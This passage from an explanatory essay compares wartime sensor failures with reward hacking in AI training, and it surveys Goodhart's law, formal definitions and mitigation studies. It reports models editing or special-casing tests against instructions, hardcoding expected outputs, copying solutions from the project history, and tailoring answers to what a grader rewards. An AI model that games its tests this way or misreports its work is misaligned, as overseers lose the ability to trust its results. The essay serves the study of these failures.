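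| Options searched | True value of the winner, no decoys | Chance that a decoy wins | Proxy score of the winner, with decoys | True value of the winner, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 90% | 6.0 | 0.3 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. With decoys, the true value peaks at about 1.6 when the search covers somewhere between 100 and 200 options, then falls. Anyone who looked only at the proxy score would think each larger search had worked better than the last.

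Testing a random sample would give little warning. The correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.71 without decoys and 0.70 with them. Nine times out of ten, a sample of 100 options would contain no decoys.

The important change is that the decoys make an error as large as 6 occur once in a thousand options, instead of about once in a billion as it would with normally distributed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how badly optimisation goes depends on such rare, large errors. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. A breakdown is more likely when errors have a long tail, meaning that very large ones are not so rare.

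In this example, if the searcher rejected every option with a score above 5, the option chosen from 10,000 would have a true value of about 2.4 instead of 0.3. This rule discards every decoy and about two good options per search. But the searcher has to know roughly where the proxy stops working, and can't learn that from the ordinary options.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Used loosely, "reward hacking" covers both halves of this example. Researchers have tried to define it more exactly, and their definitions differ on what counts as reward hacking here.

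In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders. The proxy counts as hackable even if training would never find that pair.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or does not. It sometimes gives different scores to equally good results, or the same score to unequal ones, but it never reverses the true order.

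That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, earns half a point on average from both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy but a full point from the true reward, so the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or ranks all policies equally. The result also holds if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed.

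Safe and useful simplifications do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that theorem by excluding lists with too little variety. For example, if a list has only two policies and they differ in value, a proxy can rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking, or value them equally, and none of these is a useful simplification.

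Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict, because it treats a low score for good behaviour as seriously as a high score for bad behaviour. Training on a proxy is unlikely to discover complicated behaviour that gets a low proxy score. They note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Sensor designers can't rely on this, because a diesel tank will drive down the road whether or not the detector responds to it.

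*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

In their traffic example, the true reward is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic already on it could move freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times as bad as under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

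The proxy in the search example is hackable by the strict definition even without decoys, because random errors put some pairs of options in the wrong order. Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, the natural base policy is to pick an option at random, and its average true value is 0. The search over 10,000 options averages 0.3 with decoys, so no hacking has occurred by that definition. If each decoy had a true value of −1, the search would average about −0.6, and both definitions would apply.

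The second definition is also closer to how a target signature works. Ignition noise was chosen because it matched enemy trucks well enough on particular roads in wartime, not because it matched them everywhere. Those conditions correspond to the base policy.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

If a proxy is reliable only under familiar conditions, one remedy is to keep the system close to those conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, *D*, to measure how far a new policy has moved from a base policy. It compares how often the two policies reach each situation. Suppose the base policy spends 1 percent of its time in some situation. If the new policy spends 2 percent of its time there, *D* is about 0.01. If it spends half its time there, *D* is about 24.

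They prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let *g* be the gain in the proxy and *r* the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. (This *r* is a number, unlike the scoring rule *r*(*o*).) With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

(1/*r*) × (*g* − √((1 − *r*²)*D*)).

The guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from familiar situations, and faster if the correlation is poor. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train policies to raise the proxy while penalizing this movement, measured by *D*.

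Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same idea into a contest between a policy and an imaginary opponent. The opponent can choose any reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy (their name for the base policy), since any of these could be the true one. For each policy, it picks the reward function under which that policy does worst. The aim of training is to find the policy with the best worst-case result.

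This sounds expensive, because there are infinitely many reward functions to check. But Liu and colleagues find a formula for the opponent's best choice. It gives a worst-case change in true reward of

*rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *g*²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. The two guarantees are then as follows.

| Distance from familiar behaviour, *D* | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Guarantee of Liu and colleagues |
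|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.60 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.79 |

The same gain in score guarantees a rise in the true reward in the first row, but not in the other two. A negative figure means only that the true reward could fall by that much. The newer guarantee is tighter because it uses the size of the gain to narrow the possibilities for the true reward.

A policy that always picked a decoy in the search example would do very badly on this test. Decoys make up a thousandth of the options, so *D* would be 999, and the worst-case change would be about −19 standard deviations. Training would therefore avoid decoys, even though the correlation of 0.70 doesn't show that they exist. But it would avoid an equally rare option of real value just as strongly.

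Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five simulated environments. Choosing *r* is hard because nobody can measure the correlation without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a system that controls blood glucose. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen one, the true reward may lie outside the set, and the guarantee no longer applies.

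Liu and colleagues also describe a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This makes the opponent's choice easier to interpret, because the weights show which features leave the policy most vulnerable. This version has less of an advantage if the designers have listed the wrong features.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

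The methods so far accept the proxy as given and limit how hard a system pursues it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the system should instead treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Moyes similarly called target profiles approximations of intent.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground that contains only dirt and grass. If the robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and follows the stated reward literally, it may drive through it.

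Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce the behaviour they want in the environment they have in mind. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward function from the stated one. The probability that a given reward function is the true one is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that a designer who wanted it would have written the stated one.

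Suppose lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10, and the robot initially assigns each value a probability of one third. Alice's test ground had no lava, so a designer with any of the three values in mind would have been equally happy with the stated reward. Her choice therefore gives the robot a good deal of information about grass and dirt but leaves the probability of each lava value at one third.

A robot that maximises expected reward would still cross the lava, because the average value of lava is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst plausible reward function, which gives lava a value of −10. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

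One of their tests closely resembles the problem of a target signature. The robot has two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly during training. Later it encounters ground that one sensor identifies as the target and the other as grass. The stated reward relies on only one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot goes to a place that both sensors identify as the target, in effect requiring them to agree, though nobody wrote that rule.

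The same reasoning applies to the trail. Almost every vehicle on the test roads belonged to the enemy, so "find engines" and "find enemy engines" would have given nearly the same results there. The choice of an ignition detector is therefore poor evidence of which instruction its users meant. In a busy river delta, the two instructions would give very different results, so a cautious system would hold back. To do that, it would need a record of where its designers had tested it, which an ignition detector does not have.

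The method also depends on what *h* preserves. In a harder version of the lava test, the robot had no label for lava. It avoided lava fairly reliably when it could reason from the raw sensor data, but did much worse when a classifier first labelled every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava as "target", and the robot no longer received the readings that could have shown the lava was something new.

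Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list other limits. The true reward has to be among those the robot considers, and their experiments used only simple weighted sums. Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid good surprises. In the example above, lava might have been worth +10, and a robot that avoids it for safety would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. The researchers expect a robot will need to ask its designer about such cases, which it can do only if it can still reach the designer and has time to wait for an answer.

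## Do learned systems fail in the same way, and where does the comparison break down?

Researchers who train language models to write programs can score each program twice, once with the flawed tests that set the reward and once with better tests that don't affect it. This makes coding a good place to test whether a learned system fails the way a sensor does. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) recorded both scores throughout training and looked for warning signs before the scores diverged.

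### What a model learned before it began to cheat

The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, was trained on about 3,200 programming problems. Its reward was the share of tests that each program passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three known flaws. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. The model was given neither the tests nor a list of the flaws. A complete set of tests showed whether each program worked.

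At first both scores rose. After about 100 training steps, each a round of attempts followed by an adjustment to the model, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent. It then fell to 12 percent, while the rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86 percent. By the end, about 65 percent of the programs were hacks, meaning they passed at least 80 percent of the incomplete tests but fewer than 10 percent of the complete ones.

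Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues also questioned the model about a fixed set of programs, some honest attempts and some hacks. They asked whether a program solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the answers. The model began answering the first question well around step 27, the second around step 47 and the third around step 103. It began hacking often only around step 164.

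The model's reasoning about hacks also changed between steps 40 and 200. The share of cases in which it described a hack as a correct solution fell from 82 percent to 14 percent, and by step 200 it described the program as wrong in 74 percent of cases.

To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues scored the model by the share of known hacks for which it answered all three questions well. They took 200 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before frequent hacking began and grouped them by this score and by how much the model was already hacking. The table gives each group's hack rate 20 steps later.

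| Combined score | Hacking now: under 5% | Hacking now: 5–15% | Hacking now: 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

One model rarely hacked but had a high score, while another was already hacking in 15 to 30 percent of attempts but had a low score. The first model later hacked more than the second.

The table accounts for current hacking but not for training time. The score rises during training, so high-scoring checkpoints are probably later ones, and the number of training steps might forecast hacking nearly as well. The questions may also have supplied part of the answer, because they mention a "limited proxy evaluator" and ask how a program could get past it. A high score shows that the model could reason about the gap when asked, but not that it did so unprompted.

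Beigi and colleagues found firmer evidence inside the model. They identified patterns of internal activity that accompanied good answers to the three questions, then removed those patterns. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 percent. More programs then failed outright, so the removal didn't solve the problem, but it suggests that the questions measured something the model used when it hacked.

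### What happened when the tests changed

At step 180, when about 40 percent of the model's programs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the model about the change.

For three of the copies, the researchers repaired two of the flaws and left the third. Hacking shifted to the remaining flaw, and sixty steps later between 49 and 61 percent of all programs exploited it, depending on the flaw. Drivers on the Ho Chi Minh Trail had similarly moved from bombed roads to others. The model's answers about the remaining flaw also improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to exploit that flaw more.

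Another copy trained on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but its combined score stayed at about 0.73. Someone auditing the model's programs during this training would have found almost nothing wrong. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues brought back the original flawed tests, and hacking became frequent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

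A model can be expected to relearn quickly something it has practised before, so the rebound alone doesn't show that the knowledge behind the combined score caused it. Beigi and colleagues report a rebound test only for the copy trained on the complete tests. The copy that received random rewards would have been a useful comparison, because its score fell to about 0.15.

### Tests that reject every correct program

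The flaws in that study let wrong programs pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) instead gave already trained models tests that contradict the task. In one problem, they changed a test's expected answer for a certain input from 2 to 3. A correct program now fails (a miss), and any program that passes must have departed from the task (a false alarm). Because every pass is a hack, the pass rate measures hacking without a second score.

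Researchers changed one expected value in the tests for each of 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered bug-fixing tasks but only 2.9 percent of the self-contained ones. The instructions told models not to edit the tests. Some edited them anyway, and others wrote programs that recognised a particular test or counted how many times they had been called, then changed their answers accordingly.

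The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On one set of self-contained problems, GPT-5's pass rate dropped from 92 percent to 1 percent when the instructions told it to stop and report flawed tests. The loosest instructions had asked models to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of those passes reflect the conflicting instructions more than disregard for what the model was told.

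That explanation doesn't cover the bug-fixing tasks. Even under strict instructions, GPT-5 passed 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. When Zhong and colleagues let it end the task and ask for a person, the figure fell to 9 percent. The same option lowered the rate much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about today's models.

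A natural remedy is to teach the model a rule against gaming its tests. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They trained it on a written constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks with exploitable rewards and measured the result on the self-contained problems from *ImpossibleBench*.

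The same coding training raised the hack rate of the original model, which hadn't learned the constitution, from 3 to 38 percent. The models that had learned it still learned to hack. Khursheed and colleagues also spent about a quarter of each training step on questions that rewarded following the constitution, but this didn't reduce hacking on the coding tasks.

On short writing tasks with an obvious way to game the grading, the models with the constitution hacked about half as often as the model without it, even after the coding training. The rule apparently held up better in situations that didn't resemble the ones where training had rewarded breaking it. Every coding task in the experiment was exploitable, though, so the pressure to hack was probably greater than in an ordinary mix of tasks.

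### A second score as ground truth

For a learned system, a second and more trusted score can play the part of the airmen who looked at the road in Laos.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (AI systems that write and revise programs with little help) 30 large tasks, ranging from a data-reading program to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. A program that does what the task describes should pass both sets, so Zhao and colleagues use the difference between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking.

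One task was to write a compiler that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. An agent instead produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program with its expected output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure compared versions only by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

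Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. That counts as a false alarm, but it may reflect limited skill as much as hacking.

Two benchmarks seem to disagree about capable models. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, whereas stronger models generally hacked more in *ImpossibleBench*. This is probably because a weak model can fail *SpecBench*'s hidden tests simply by being unable to build the program. In *ImpossibleBench*, no model can pass honestly, and more skill makes it easier to cheat.

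Making more of the checks visible did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 on the compiler task.

Another source of ground truth is the record of how an agent reached its answer. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests. They counted a violation only where the record showed that there was a way around the task, that the agent deliberately chose to use it, and that this was connected to the score. The figures below come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks.

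| Company | Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In many of the violations, the model found the official solution in the project's stored history and copied it. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 passed, the violation rate fell from 67 percent to 11 percent, so the fall in the newest models is not just a result of comparing different tasks. But access to the project history and the internet differed between runs, so the newer models may have had fewer chances to cheat. Luo and colleagues do not credit the fall to better alignment.

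Their method has the same limitation as the Air Force's truck count. It starts from reported successes, so it can find passes that an agent did not earn but not correct programs that the tests rejected. The automated judges could also be wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and disagreed about whether five of the passes were legitimate. The judges matched the researchers' detailed labels on all 31 attempts where those labels agreed, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

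### Training searches for what scores well

If lightning triggers an ignition detector one time in a thousand, it will keep doing so at that rate while the weather stays the same. But training makes any behaviour that scores well more common, including false alarms.

Suppose a model cheats in one attempt in 1,000. A cheat always passes the tests, while an honest attempt passes half the time. In each round, training keeps only the attempts that passed and has the model imitate them in the same proportions. A cheat is twice as likely to be kept as an honest attempt, so the odds of cheating double every round.

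| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that really succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 25% |
| 15 | 97% | 99% | 1% |

After five rounds, someone who read 30 attempts would expect to find about one cheat, and after ten rounds, half of all attempts would be cheats.

If honest attempts pass with probability *q*, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of 1/*q* each round. At *q* = 0.9, cheating would take about 66 rounds to reach half of all attempts, and at *q* = 1 it would not spread at all. Training also cannot reinforce a cheat that the model never produces. Real training is noisier, but the example shows why an error rate measured before training can be a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

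This difference makes the sensors a stronger warning, because their errors did harm even without multiplying. It also means that we can learn little about AI from the wartime error rates themselves.

One objection is that the comparison should be with the whole campaign, not just the sensor. The detectors in Laos did not adapt, but the people around them tried different approaches and kept what worked. Drivers continued to use the roads on which trucks got through, and gunship crews adopted a scoring rule that raised their count. On this view, both the campaign and the training experiments involved selection. Selection was much slower in Laos, where a new approach might take a season to show results. The drivers' choices also produced misses, while the training experiments mostly produced false alarms.

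### Who finds the gap

In war, the enemy had to guess what a sensor responded to in order to exploit it, and seldom learned whether the guess was correct. Soldiers who hung up buckets of urine, for example, could not see the sensor's needle in the helicopter. A model in training gets a score after every attempt, so it can find a flaw without understanding how the evaluator works. In the study by Beigi and colleagues, the model found flaws in tests that it had never seen.

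The historical lesson is more pressing when a system so easily finds the gap between the observable feature and the intended goal. But the lesson applies less well in another respect, because the designers of a learned system control the cause of the problem. The model largely stopped reward hacking while it trained on a better reward, whereas the Americans had no such control over North Vietnam's drivers.

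An enemy will also reliably look for gaps in a target signature, while a trained model may not exploit a gap in its specified goal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Unlike an army, which can't choose an enemy that doesn't use decoys, a company can use such results to choose between models, provided the test resembles the work they will do.

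That condition may be hard to meet. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games containing deliberate loopholes and found that hacking in one setting did not predict hacking in another. Hacking rates varied widely even among loopholes of the same type. A rate measured on one set of loopholes therefore depends on the test conditions as much as the ignition detector's trial figures did.

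Designers can also change the evaluator as the model changes, which makes training look more like a contest between the two. Wang and colleagues warn that both may then converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. For example, a language model that grades answers could miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.

### A model of the evaluator

A language model can learn a great deal about the person or program that scores it and act on what it learns, whereas an ignition detector contains no information about how Task Force Alpha judged it.

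The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In one example, someone asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but stray text in the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

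To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of writing a Python loop, while OpenAI's leadership preferred the ordinary way. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used the compact form than the second. If the first copy used it 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour.

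The comparison needs both copies because a single model that switched to compact loops after reading about the grader might have assumed that users wanted them too, or might have used them because the documents brought them to mind. Making the grader's preference conflict with another authority's makes these explanations less likely.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed fairly small. The method also gave a sensible result for a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. That model had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

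This difference undermines one of the better remedies from the sensor cases. Trucks made the same ignition noise whether or not Task Force Alpha was running a trial, so the trial could show how they behaved at other times. A model that tracks what its grader rewards may behave differently when it expects a stricter grader. In two honesty tests, the late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended far more than an early checkpoint's on what the model believed the grader rewarded. A second score is useful as ground truth only if expecting that score doesn't change the model's behavior.

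People in wartime also knew how others would judge them. AC-130 crews, for example, knew what they could report as a destroyed truck. Because the crews were part of the same system as the sensors, the contrast is clear for the equipment but not for the organisation that used it.

Designers can also measure what a model has learned about its evaluator, which can help them detect problems. Examining a detector could reveal that it would miss diesels, but the detector itself would not change as more diesels appeared on the road. Højmark and colleagues propose checking what the model has learned about its evaluator during training, and Beigi and colleagues offer their combined score as an early warning. Neither measurement has yet been shown to prevent failures in an ordinary training run, and the o3 results depend on beliefs that the researchers implanted.

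### Whether the fault spreads

A detector that mistakes lightning for a truck does not become worse at anything else. Some researchers suspect that learning to cheat on coding tasks may also lead a model to misbehave elsewhere. If so, comparing models to sensors would understate the danger.

The evidence so far is mixed. Beigi and colleagues asked each checkpoint questions unrelated to coding and recorded how often the answers showed harmful or deceptive aims. The combined score from the coding tests accounted for 77 percent of the variation in that rate between checkpoints. Both measures rose during training, which would by itself produce some correlation, although the combined score rose about 45 steps earlier.

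In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. The cheating spread to new kinds of coding task, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither model developed the severe misbehaviour that earlier work had reported. Khursheed and colleagues, who used some of the same tasks, also found almost none. Cheating therefore seems to spread readily to similar tasks, but whether it spreads to unrelated behaviour may depend on details of the training that nobody has yet identified.

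### Running the training again

Seventh Air Force could not repeat the 1970–71 dry season with different sensors, but people who train a model can save a copy, change one thing and compare the results, as Beigi and colleagues did at step 180. They can also keep every attempt for later inspection. The historical lesson about delay therefore applies less to learned systems, since much of the trouble in Laos came from dangerous roads, hidden wrecks and the lack of a comparison group.

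Researchers have already used repeated training to compare remedies for reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes two settings that led a small model, Qwen3-4B, to hack. In one, the model could overwrite its tests, and in the other, it earned part of its reward by flattering people who asked medical questions. The remedies included penalizing attempts that a monitor flagged as hacks. The best of these remedies produced models that performed about as well as models trained without the loophole.

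Designers can sometimes find a fault before training begins. *SpecGuard* (2026) is a tool that compares a task's tests with its description and tries to prove that they conflict. On 22 cases from real software projects, it reported a conflict in nine and supplied a computer-checked proof for eight. It found no conflict in one and reached no conclusion in the other twelve. Nobody could have checked a sensor against its users' intentions so formally, but the tool settled fewer than half the cases, so most of the work is still left to people.

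Running training again helps only if someone can recognise the failure. In many of these experiments, the researchers knew about the loopholes, or had planted them, before training started. A company that doesn't know about a loophole has no reason to change anything, even if it has saved many copies of the model. Qi, Wright and colleagues write in *training a misaligned reward seeker* that reward hacking is very hard to remove from large training runs and will probably get harder to remove as models improve.

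Luo and colleagues had this difficulty when they repaired one of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They blocked the route an agent had taken through the project's history, and replaying that agent's actions no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the files, and one agent found it in a fresh set of seven attempts. After they removed that copy, none of the next few attempts reached the protected material, which is weak evidence that no other route existed. If each attempt still had a one-in-seven chance of finding a route, eight attempts in a row would all miss it 29 percent of the time.
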